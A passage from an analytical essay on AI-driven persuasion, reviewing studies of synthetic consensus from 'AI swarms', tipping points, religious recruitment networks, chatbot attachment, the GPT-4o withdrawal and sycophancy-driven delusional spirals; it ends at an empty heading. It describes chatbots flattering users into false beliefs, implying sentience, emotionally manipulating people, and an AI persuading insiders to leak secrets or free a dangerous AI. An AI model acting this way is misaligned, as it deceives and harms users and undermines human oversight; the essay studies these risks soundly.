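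Chatbots cost an estimated $48 to $74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for video advertisements, so the obstacle was scale, not price. A company whose assistant people already use every day would not have to buy their attention.

### Faking a crowd

People also take cues from what others seem to think. The Nazi marches through Hamburg needed real marchers, but online, accounts are enough to make a crowd. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science* by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), warns that one operator could run a "malicious AI swarm" of thousands of accounts that pass for independent people. Each account has a lasting identity and a memory. The accounts pursue a shared goal in varied words, adjust to people's reactions in real time, can work across several platforms and need little human supervision.

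Platforms could often catch older bots because many accounts posted similar things at similar times. AI accounts could pick up a community's slang, keep irregular hours and take part in ordinary conversation for months. Their operator could then introduce a claim into several communities with little contact between them, and have other accounts like and repeat it. A reader who saw the claim among both conservatives and progressives might think each side had reached it independently.

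Agreement among a hundred people is good evidence if each of them has looked into the matter separately. If one operator controls a hundred accounts that agree, the reader has heard only one opinion. Schroeder and colleagues call this apparent agreement a synthetic consensus and think people could accept it without hearing a better argument.

They present these harms as possibilities that depend partly on how platforms reward and police such accounts. The best-known human-run operation seems to have achieved little. When Russia's Internet Research Agency posted on Twitter around the 2016 American election, one percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues use the case to show how cost and slowness limit human operators. But posting more would probably not have been enough, because most users hardly saw the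 material. A swarm would have to get into communities that the Russian accounts never reached.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put each of 127 participants in a group chat with three AI agents. On questions of fact, opinions moved fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the participant from the start. On questions of value, the shifts were smaller and less consistent. Some participants thought the agents sounded scripted, suspected coordinated pressure and became surer of their original opinion.

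### When a quarter of the group is enough

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured how large a determined minority must be to change what everyone else does. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members were paired at random, and both partners named a pictured face without conferring. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody knew how big the group was or saw any choices except their own and their partner's. Even so, every group quickly settled on a single name.

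The experimenters then added confederates, who secretly worked for them and kept giving a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, an average of 6 percent of the other members used the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent, most of the other members switched. In one pair of groups, one extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

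A minority can be enough because each switch makes the next one more likely. In Centola and colleagues' model, people choose the name that would have worked best with their last dozen or so partners. Most people don't meet enough confederates using a new name in a short time to switch. Occasionally someone does, and then uses the new name with everyone they meet.

A name for a face is very different from a political or religious belief. No name was truer than another, nobody had grown up with one, and the experimenters paid people to match. Someone who thinks vaccines are safe usually loses no money when a stranger disagrees. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal threshold and that emotional commitment could make real conventions harder to overturn, though in their model a bias towards the old convention raised the threshold only slightly. Their result applies best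 where people mainly want to do what others do, such as when deciding how rude to be on a forum.

The threshold also makes small communities much easier targets than large ones. To control a quarter of the accounts, an operator needs one fake account for every three real people. This is 100 fake accounts in a forum of 300 people, but 100 million on a platform of 300 million.

### A few people in key posts

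Some outcomes depend on very few people, as Hitler's appointment as chancellor did. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) lists people whom a persuasive AI might target, including lawmakers, government officials, possible informants and the developers who decide whether an AI system gets internet access. It also describes criminals who used generative AI to pose as the chief financial officer of the engineering firm Arup and got an employee to send them $25 million. The employee had to believe one false thing, and only long enough to send the money.

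A success rate that would keep a movement tiny can be high enough here. Suppose that any one of 300 employees could leak a secret file, and that a machine has a one percent chance of persuading each of them. The chance that it persuades at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

A missionary with the same success rate would expect to convert three of 300 people, but the AI could approach all 300 at once and tell each a different story.

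This calculation assumes that each person's decision is independent of the others' and that failed attempts have no consequences. If the machine approached people one at a time, one in 20 of those who refused reported it, and the first report ended the campaign, the chance of success would fall to about 17 percent. The calculation also assumes that persuading any one employee is enough. If the plan needed three particular people, each with a one percent chance of agreeing, it would succeed one time in a million. Organizations can therefore protect themselves by making it easy to report strange approaches and by requiring several people to approve anything dangerous.

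### Reasons to expect less influence

Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that persuasive AI will change little because both sides will use it. In the election example, if B also had an equally persuasive AI that reached 20 percent of the voters, A's net gain would fall from 60,000 votes to 20,000, and A would lose. But campaigns cancel out only if they have similar reach, and one company or government might control the assistant that most people use. Opponents also have to know about a campaign to answer it, so a private approach to one official may meet no opposition.

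Many people also pay little attention to politics. Participants in experiments agree to sit through a conversation that people elsewhere can ignore. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in an experiment would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 percent. If the same reduction applied to conversations with an AI, A's 60,000 extra votes would fall to 8,400. Inattention protects people less against a fake consensus, because those who don't look into a question have little to judge by except what others seem to think.

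People may go along with a crowd without believing what it says. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 describe an abstract shape over 40 rounds. Members worked in random pairs and saw how similar their descriptions were. The number of AI agents among the 24 members varied. With 18 agents, the six people came to describe the shape largely in the agents' terms, but they agreed with the group's final description less than people in a group with three agents did. Adding agents also did not steadily increase conformity, as groups with eight or 12 agents converged less than an all-human group.

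*Risks from AI persuasion* distinguishes beliefs that guide what people do from beliefs they profess mainly to show which group they belong to. Barnes thinks professed beliefs are easier to change and matter less, but also that a few people are more likely to act on a belief when more people profess it. Outward conformity can also have effects of its own, as when the prisoners' peace petitions in Korea alarmed people in America.

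### Which catastrophes need believers

Swinging a close election would be a catastrophe only if the winner went on to cause one. Schroeder and colleagues describe a more direct danger, in which an AI swarm spreads doubts about courts and election commissions until people will accept "emergency" measures, such as postponing a vote. They also expect swarms to harass journalists and politicians until some withdraw from public life. Barnes worries about highly persuasive AI that passes ideologies on intact. Parents would let their children see only material that fits the parents' ideology, for fear that a rival AI might manipulate them. The result could be groups that cannot cooperate, or a permanent authoritarian state. Barnes's scenario requires people to hold to an ideology, whereas the swarms need only make them doubt institutions or withdraw from public life.

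| Outcome | What people have to do | How far they must be persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous candidate wins a close election | Tens of thousands vote differently once | One preference, held until polling day |
| A government postpones an election indefinitely | Most people don't resist, and some officials cooperate | Doubt or resignation |
| Critics leave public life | The targets fall silent | Not at all, if they are frightened or worn out |
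| An insider leaks a secret or frees a dangerous AI | One person or a few people act | Perhaps one false belief |
| A movement's members break the law or risk their lives for it | Followers make costly sacrifices for years | Total conversion |
| Closed ideological groups last for generations | Members shut out other views and raise their children to do the same | Deep and lasting belief |

The research on cults is most relevant to the last two rows, where an AI would have to win devoted followers and keep them. An authoritarian state could begin with a public that is merely resigned, since a government can postpone an election if few people protest. To stay in power for decades, it would also need police and officials who keep obeying. Some might obey out of conviction, but pay and fear could be enough for many of the others.

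## Do personal ties cause conversion?

Whether they expect AI to convert few people or many, writers can agree that most recruits join through friends and relatives. They disagree about why. If friendship itself changes minds, a persuader without friends will fail however good its message is. But members may mostly be recruiting acquaintances who would have welcomed the message from anyone, and an AI that reaches everyone would find those people too.

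### One in a thousand doors

The most quoted figures come from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormon church), which keeps detailed records of its missionaries' work. For *Networks of Faith* (1980), Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge obtained data on all the missionaries in Washington State in 1976 and 1977. About one door-to-door contact in 1,000 led to a conversion, compared with about half of the meetings arranged in the home of a potential convert's Mormon friend or relative.

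Referrals fell in between. Everton's *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?* (2013) gives a success rate of 7 percent when a Mormon had suggested the contact but the missionaries didn't say who, and 8 percent when they named the person. For comparison, The Perfect Response's *What We Can Learn From the Persuasion of LDS Missionaries* cites an estimate that a missionary makes thousands of contacts a year and converts four to seven people.

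Stark (1998), in *The Basis of Mormon Success*, concluded that missionaries are not the main agents of conversion. Ordinary members arouse their friends' interest, and missionaries then teach those friends and prepare them for baptism. An article in the church's magazine told members to befriend non-Mormons first and not to discuss religion until the friendship had formed.

Other movements show the same pattern. In *Social Networks and Social Movements*, Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980) compiled recruitment figures for groups as different as Catholic Pentecostals and the March of Dimes, an American health charity. All but one had recruited more than half of their members through friends and relatives, and several had recruited more than 90 percent that way. The exception was Hare Krishna, with about 3 percent.

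Marc Sageman reported a similar figure in 2004 for the global Salafi jihad, the movement that includes al-Qaeda. According to Everton's *Networks and Religion*, 83 percent of the people Sageman studied had joined through a social tie. Sageman thought anger at American policy might enlarge the pool of possible recruits, but that generally only those who knew someone in the movement joined it.

### Why the contrast is too large

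The Mormon conversion rate is 500 times as high for meetings in a friend's home as for door-to-door visits, but this ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the setting because the two rates count different people. The door-to-door rate includes everyone who answered the door, most of whom wanted the missionaries to leave, while the rate for home meetings includes only people who had agreed to meet missionaries at a Mormon's house. Stark acknowledges that friends or relatives have often brought a person to "a serious level of interest" before the missionaries appear.

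How much more effective friendship looks depends on the stage from which conversions are counted. Suppose that Mormon families mention their church to 100 friends, ten agree to meet the missionaries, and five convert. The missionaries also knock on 10,000 doors, 100 people invite them in for a proper lesson, and ten convert. These invented numbers match the published rates of one conversion for every two meetings arranged through friends and one for every 1,000 doors. Counted from the first contact, the conversion rates are 5 percent for friends and 0.1 percent for doors, so friendship looks 50 times as effective. Counted from the first lesson, the rates are 50 percent and 10 percent, so it looks five times as effective.

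The referral rates also suggest that much of the difference comes from selecting people who are likely to listen. The rate rose from 0.1 to 7 percent even when the missionaries concealed which friend had referred them, so the people they visited could not have been trying to please that friend. Revealing the friend's name raised the rate by only one more percentage point. Some of these people may have thought well of Mormons because they knew one, but more probably their friends had named them because they seemed receptive.

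König (1999), in *Patterns of Movement Recruitment*, makes a similar suggestion about Nichiren Shoshu, the Buddhist movement that David Snow joined as an observer. Recruiting through acquaintances may have worked better than recruiting strangers simply because members knew which acquaintances to ask. Their recruitment of strangers was amateurish: they approached whoever was walking past or eating in a restaurant.

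A fairer test would compare people who have all agreed to a lesson. *What Missionary Activities Lead to Baptisms?* (Poulsen, 2026) comes close, using weekly reports from 233 Mormon missionaries in southern Brazil in 2011. The missionaries taught about a quarter of their lessons with a local church member present. Poulsen estimates how baptisms changed when the same missionaries, in the same area, taught more lessons of either kind than usual, controlling for anything that affected the whole mission in a given week. A hundred extra lessons with a member present were associated with 1.58 extra baptisms the following week, about 1.8 times the 0.86 associated with a hundred extra lessons without one.

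Even 1.8 could be too high, because missionaries may try harder to bring a member along when a prospect looks promising. It could also understate the effect of friendship, since the member present was often someone the prospect had only just met. Referrals, which more often involve people who already know each other, were not followed by more baptisms within four weeks, and neither were extra contacts with strangers. Poulsen concluded that the missionaries should have spent less time looking for new people and more time finding members to accompany them.

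Some missionaries also did much better than others. Differences between missionaries accounted for 39 percent of the variation in baptisms that Poulsen's model explained, compared with 16 percent for all the lessons and contacts they reported. Some of that 39 percent is luck rather than skill, because a model with a separate term for every missionary also fits chance differences between them. Still, the gap is a reason to think that a better recruiter could win more converts from the same towns.

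### Counting the friends who stayed at home

Figures such as Sageman's 83 percent have a different weakness, because they describe only people who joined. In *Beyond Structural Analysis*, McAdam (2001) points out that many people who never join a movement also know someone in it. If 83 percent of people who never joined also knew a member, knowing one would make no difference to whether someone joined.

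This objection can be roughly checked for a small movement. Snow and Phillips found 330 testimonies in Nichiren Shoshu's newspaper with enough detail about how the convert had met the movement. Friends had recruited 58 percent of these converts, relatives 24 percent and strangers 18 percent. Suppose that each of the movement's 200,000 claimed members knew 100 outsiders. At most 20 million people, about 9 percent of Americans, would then have known a member. If that 9 percent supplied the 82 percent of converts recruited by friends or relatives, a person who knew a member was more than 40 times as likely to join as one who didn't. The true ratio may have been higher, since the movement probably exaggerated its membership.

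So the link between personal ties and joining is real, at least for this movement, but it may not be causal. People tend to make friends with others like themselves, and the friends of a Californian Buddhist may have been unusually open to Buddhism before anyone invited them to chant.

McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, partly separates the effect of interest from that of friendship. It compared student volunteers who went to Mississippi with applicants who withdrew. All of them had been interested enough to apply, yet the best predictor of who went was whether they knew someone else who was going or was active in the civil rights movement. But the applicants already believed in the cause, so the study is evidence that ties turn belief into action, which is the step from verbal to total conversion, and does not show that ties produce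 the belief.

### From seven conditions to two

Snow and Phillips also used the testimonies to test the rest of Lofland and Stark's model. Only 22 percent of the converts had been religious seekers or had looked to religion to solve their problems, while 35 percent had relied on things like drugs, dieting or exercise. One woman had thought of herself as a political revolutionary.

Snow and Phillips concluded that turning points may be a product of conversion rather than a cause. Some 72 percent of the testimonies mentioned an event that might qualify, such as a divorce or the loss of a job. But when converts spoke of the turning point in their lives, they usually meant something that happened after they had joined. For one woman, it was a convention at which the movement's president turned and waved in her direction.

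The condition about outside ties did not hold either. Nichiren Shoshu wanted its members to keep their friends, because every friend was a possible convert. It also taught members to blame themselves for their misfortunes, which could make them easier to live with. One young woman decided that the faults she had been criticizing in her roommate were her own, and the two began to get along.

Of the conditions for conversion that Snow and Phillips tested, they found support only for bonds with members and intensive interaction. Of the 15 most active members in the local group that Snow attended, friends or acquaintances had recruited ten, spouses two, another relative one and strangers two. Snow and Phillips report that people recruited by strangers on the street converted only if they then became attached to someone in the group. The recruiter usually took charge of the newcomer, answering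 questions, visiting them at home to correct their chanting, and leading trips to recruit others.

Greil and Rudy reached the same conclusion after comparing ten case studies, the only ones they knew of with enough information on the seven conditions. Bonds with members mattered in eight of the ten groups. They count intensive interaction as important in all ten, although their table has no evidence about it for the Mormons. Seeking and weak outside ties each appeared in six groups. These two conditions mattered most where the public looked down on the group and joining meant starting a new life, as in the Unification Church. A person who joins a respectable group can keep their old friends and may bring them into the group.

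This result seems to give only limited support to the view that machines can get around the limits. The conditions that survived are the ones a recruiter supplies, and most of those that failed describe the recruit, but the surviving conditions may be necessary without being sufficient. Guests at the Unification Church's residential workshops spent days in the constant company of friendly members, and nine in ten of the guests Barker studied still did not join. Greil and Rudy describe a study by the psychiatrist Marc Galanter that compared workshop guests who joined with guests who didn't. Those who joined had a stronger need for companionship and fewer affiliations outside the church. The guests had all met the same recruiters, so at least part of the difference came from the guests themselves.

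Two further problems call for caution. First, anyone who spends several evenings a week with a group will probably make friends there, so a member's bonds may result from joining. Second, both pairs of researchers discount cases that don't fit by questioning whether they were conversions. Greil and Rudy doubt that the Mormon recruits in their comparison had really converted, because the original study did not show that their outlook had changed. Snow and Phillips say much the same about a UFO group. If people who join without a bond do not count as converts, no case could show that conversion can happen without one.

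### People who joined without a friend inside

A movement has no members when it begins, as McAdam notes, so somebody has to join without knowing one. The question is how far a movement can grow by recruiting people who don't know a member.

The sociologists Robert Balch and David Taylor studied the UFO group that later became Heaven's Gate. Recruits almost never formed close ties with members before joining, and members gave them little support afterwards. Yet the group demanded that they give up their old lives and devote themselves to it. Snow and Phillips reply that the recruits were already "metaphysical seekers", who saw joining as the next step in a search they had begun long before. They may therefore not have converted in Lofland and Stark's sense, but they still gave up a great deal for people they barely knew. A persuader without any personal ties might win similar commitment from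 people who already hold most of the beliefs it needs. The number it could win over would then depend on how many such people there are.

Hare Krishna required members to break their ties with outsiders, so they had no outside friends to invite and had to recruit strangers in public places. Everton thinks this is why the movement stayed small. Hare Krishna is still one of the eight groups in which Greil and Rudy found that bonds with members were important, so converts must usually have formed these bonds after meeting members as strangers.

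Researchers disagree about how much China's unregistered Protestant congregations, known as house churches, rely on personal ties to recruit. Carsten Vala and Kevin O'Brien argued in 2007 that these churches recruit a substantial number of people from outside their members' social networks. Rodney Stark and Xiuhua Wang reported in 2015 that 90 percent of rural Chinese Christians first encountered Christianity through acquaintances, relatives or neighbours. Everton, who describes both studies, observes that Stark and Wang do not answer Vala and O'Brien directly. Both could be right, because the remaining 10 percent would be many people in a country as large as China, the rural figure may not hold in cities, and an "acquaintance" could be someone the convert had met only recently.

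The early Mormons are a more surprising exception, because the modern Mormon figures are the main evidence for the network limit. In *The Early Church, Social Networks, and Conversion*, published in Times and Seasons, Stephen Cranney examined how people in Kirtland, Ohio, an early centre of the church, first came across it. Of the 166 people for whom surviving documents gave enough information, 47 percent said they had heard about the church through missionaries or printed material. Some of them may also have known members beforehand, since the documents are not always clear. Hearing about a church also comes well before joining it, so the figure doesn't show what persuaded these people to join.

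Cranney nevertheless thinks that Stark is mostly right, because the church's earliest members came largely from a few clusters of families and friends. In Cranney's view, cold contact is useful for reaching a new cluster once recruiters have exhausted the old ones. Parley Pratt, who knew no Mormons before he converted, became the church's link to a preacher named Sidney Rigdon. According to Stark, Rigdon then brought in more than a hundred members of his congregation in 1830. The whole church had only 280 members at the end of that year. Cold contact can therefore matter a great deal even though it nearly always fails, if the few people it converts have many friends.

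The Mormon mission to Britain seems to have worked on a larger scale. Missionaries landed at Liverpool in 1837, began preaching in the mill town of Preston and baptized several hundred people by the end of the year. By 1850 there were more than 30,000 Mormons in Britain, not counting those who had emigrated. Cranney mentions the hypothesis that even apparent mass conversions like this one spread mostly through personal ties. Stark himself puts more weight on what the British wanted. Many were desperately poor and resented churches that charged rent for pews, and the Mormons offered free seats and a way to reach America.

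### What a friend does that a stranger cannot

The sociologist Roger Gould compared discovering that activists know other activists to noticing that plague victims have been in contact with other plague victims. The observation is true, but it doesn't explain how the plague spreads. Snow and Phillips suggest that a personal tie carries information, makes the message more credible and adds pressure to consider it. McAdam adds the rewards of company and approval. Strangers and texts can provide only some of these things.

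Delivering the message is the part of conversion that least requires a friend. Nearly half of Cranney's Kirtland sample heard it from missionaries or from print. Stark and Bainbridge, quoted by König, thought that the mass media create and sustain interest in the occult, and that it does not spread through social networks at all. But such an interest can remain casual, as when someone reads horoscopes for a lifetime without giving astrology any more of their time. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society describes Stark and Bainbridge's category of "audience cults", whose followers consume ideas without any real organization or commitment.

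Strangers and texts can also earn some trust. People can come to trust a text because of its connection to another they already accept. Stark points out that Mormon missionaries could offer Christians the Book of Mormon as an addition to their Bible, while Hare Krishna missionaries had to ask them to replace the Bible with the Bhagavad Gita. A friend adds a personal example. A local member at a Brazilian lesson could describe what joining the church had done for someone with a life much like the listener's. This kind of trust requires somebody whose life the listener can picture, but not a long friendship.

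Rewarding belief usually takes more time. A pamphlet can contain a promise of heaven, but it can't provide company. A stranger can, for example by inviting someone to dinner, and may become a friend that way. Miss Lee, the Unification Church's missionary, knew none of her first three converts until she became a lodger in the home of one of them. The rewards can also be practical. From 1849 the Mormon church lent British converts the money for their passage to America and helped them settle there. An organization can do this for people it has never met.

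Only someone who already matters to a person can give them more to lose by refusing. A missionary on the doorstep has no friendship to withdraw, so the person loses nothing by closing the door. But the person may go along with a wife, a workmate or an old friend to avoid hurting them.

Everton describes a study of this kind of pressure by Christopher Ellison and Darren Sherkat, who used a national survey of Black Americans from 1979–80. In the rural South, where the church was the centre of Black social life, 41 percent attended a few times a month, compared with 21 percent outside the South. People in the South who saw their friends more often also went to church more often, but the survey showed no such link elsewhere. Ellison and Sherkat argue that some people who would rather have stayed at home went just often enough to keep their neighbours' respect. How often people see their friends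 is a crude measure of social pressure, so this evidence is only suggestive. If they are right, though, the pressure changed how often people went to church more than it changed what they believed.

The same pressure can also stop people from joining. McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen argued in 1993 that a recruiting attempt succeeds when the person connects the movement with an identity they already value, the people who support that identity approve, and no one else important to them objects strongly. The newly married student left Miss Lee's group because his wife objected.

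## Can a machine take the place of a personal tie?

A friend inside a movement delivers its message, makes it more credible, offers company and approval, and gives the recruit something to lose by refusing. A chatbot can easily deliver a message, since about 900 million people use ChatGPT every week. The other functions depend on whether people trust the chatbot, grow attached to it, and feel pressure to go along with it.

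*The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. People can use a chatbot this way without depending on it, and several trials have tried to measure how strong the bond becomes.

### Company and attachment

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss set personal topics, set impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

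Most participants did not seem eager to use the chatbot more than they had to. They spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with it, barely above the minimum, and a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), notes that each received $100 for finishing. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Intimate topics did not create a stronger bond either, as people who had to discuss personal matters, such as what they were most grateful for, ended up slightly less dependent than people who could discuss anything.

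Participants who talked to the chatbot longest finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than others who had started with similar scores. But they chose how long to talk, so their loneliness may have led to the long conversations rather than the reverse. On average, loneliness fell slightly during the trial, and so did time spent with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out other causes of these changes, such as the holidays.

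Two smaller trials did include people who used no chatbot. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment with 296 students in their first term at university. For two weeks, each texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9 percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

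In the other trial, 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and that four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. However, *CoMPASS* (2026) cites a study in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

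The students' result counts against the idea that recruiters are hard to replace because they are good at making friends. The fellow student was a stranger with no training, while the researchers had designed the chatbot to be an ideal friend. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense that another person knows them. If he is right, even a more skilful chatbot might not give people that sense, though almost any human can.

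The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied people's attachment to chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a chatbot's internal calculations to make its replies warmer or colder in measured steps. The warmest version expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the coldest was formal and distant. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

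Participants enjoyed the chatbot less over time, even as they grew more attached to it. In the first session, they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. They also came to feel less understood by the chatbot. Yet their sadness at the end of conversations rose by about two points a week, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. When the study ended, 44 percent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as among people in a parallel study who had talked to the chatbot only once.

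Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their feelings changed, and found that 23 percent came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure is hard to interpret, because random variation in the two sets of ratings could put about a quarter of people in that group. The randomized comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed this pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, it was one more for every 11.

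People became most attached to a moderately warm version of the chatbot, and the warmest version put them off. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made almost no difference to how much people liked it. A month of conversations had no measurable effect on loneliness or social connection, whichever version people used.

People in these trials spent little time with a model that is now well behind the best ones. Twenty ten-minute sessions add up to less than three and a half hours, whereas guests at a Unification Church workshop spent whole days with members. Longer use seems to suit only some people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Of the 439 who answered a second survey about a year after the first, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. Another 743 never answered it, so the true share who stopped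 could be higher or lower.

### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

Stronger bonds became visible in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected reactions in Japanese and English. One Japanese user compared the old model to "a friend of my heart" and reported crying all morning. Others described the new model as cold and robotic and campaigned under #keep4o. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash was severe enough that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. The company retired it in February 2026.

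Grief was only part of the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of an emotional bond in 402 of 1,482 posts, or 27 percent. Many other posts came from customers who had built their work around GPT-4o, had received no warning, or objected to losing the choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed 11 percent of about 57,000 posts as about collective action, such as circulating petitions and keeping the issue in public view.

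So bonds with a machine can help bring strangers together. No human could have been a close companion to so many of these people at once, and they could organize quickly because they had all lost the same thing on the same day. But these figures are counts of posts, not people, and posting takes little effort. The protesters were also defending their own access to a product, so their protest is weaker evidence that they would have given time or money to some other cause on GPT-4o's recommendation.

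The episode also exposed a weakness in such bonds, because OpenAI changed every user's companion with a single decision. A movement that loses one human recruiter keeps most of its friendships. Anyone who hoped to build a movement on attachment to a chatbot would have to control the model or depend on a company that could replace it at any time.

### Trust and pressure

Warmth does not automatically make people trust a chatbot. In the British trial, participants saw the warmer versions as more like a friend and less like a tool, by about 14 points out of 100, but found them no more helpful. The topic of conversation affected reliance more than warmth did. Reliance included acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. After four weeks, people who had discussed emotional matters scored about ten points higher on reliance than those who had discussed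 politics.

A few users give a chatbot more authority than most people would give a friend. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Some users addressed Claude as "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them, and some later regretted it.

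Of the things a personal tie does, chatbots are worst at applying pressure. A user has little to lose by disagreeing with a chatbot, and the chatbot will often change its answer. It does this because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and flatter them, which training on human ratings encourages. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes one test in which chatbots typically gave up their original position within a handful of exchanges when users kept objecting.

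Developers could build a less agreeable chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) mentions research which found that some companion apps already use emotional manipulation when people try to end a conversation. But a chatbot that complained or sulked might drive users away, as the warmest version in the British trial did, and they could easily switch to another.

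### How flattery can build a false belief

A persuader that mostly agrees with people may still harm them. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025 and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to test whether flattery alone could lead someone to such false beliefs.

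In the model, a user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and starts out undecided. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more confident she is in an answer, the more often she voices it. The chatbot then looks at two weak pieces of evidence, each pointing to the truth three times in five and away from it otherwise. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A flattering one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make something up.

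The user reasons perfectly, except that she assumes the chatbot is impartial. Each report therefore multiplies the odds she gives to the answer it supports by

(3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5.

Suppose she happens to voice the false answer first. The chatbot's support raises her confidence in it from 50 to 60 percent, which makes her more likely to voice it again and receive more support. Once supporting reports outnumber opposing ones by 12, she is more than 99 percent sure, because the odds she gives the false answer have risen to 1.5¹² to 1, or about 130 to 1.

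Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations, each up to 100 rounds long, at each of 11 levels of flattery. Users very rarely became 99 percent sure of the false answer when the chatbot was impartial, but half of them did when it always flattered. Even a chatbot that flattered in only one round in ten misled significantly more users than an impartial one.

Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence helped but did not solve the problem. A true piece of evidence chosen at random supports the false answer 40 percent of the time, but a chatbot with two pieces to choose from can find one that does 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²). Warning users that the chatbot might be flattering them also reduced the danger without removing it. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but his delusion continued.

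The model includes no people other than the user. Someone who also talked to family or read a newspaper would receive evidence that the chatbot had not selected, so the simulated rates are weak evidence of how often real users are misled. The mechanism does have some experimental support. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an online experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule. A popular chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the answer.

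Flattery is also a poor way to spread a particular doctrine, because it doesn't lead everyone to the same belief. In the simulations, the chatbot that always flattered made half of its users sure of the false answer and the other half sure of the true one, depending on which opinion they had voiced early on.

### What the cases have in common

Moore and colleagues read 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one log the chatbot's messages implied that it was. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. One user announced discoveries in mathematics and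 physics, tried to found a church, and wrote at length as a prophet who would unify figures from several religions.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports to the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. About half came from the people affected and half from relatives, partners and others who knew them. Clinicians found clear signs of delusion in 102 of the reports. Among these, the most common theme was that AI is conscious, which appeared in 47, while 18 involved religion. Fifty of the 102 described the chatbot as endorsing the person's beliefs.

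More than half of the reports listed social isolation among the outcomes, and a third listed the breakdown of a relationship. Some people may have been lonely beforehand, since companionship was the most common reason given for using the chatbot, but only a fifth of the reports mentioned it. Relatives and friends reported isolation far more often than others did, perhaps partly because their questionnaire asked about it directly.

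It is often unclear whether the chatbot or the illness came first. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had triggered his episode. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after his treatment had started. By contrast, people who reported to the Human Line Project suspected a new mental illness in about 45 percent of cases.

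### How common are these delusions?

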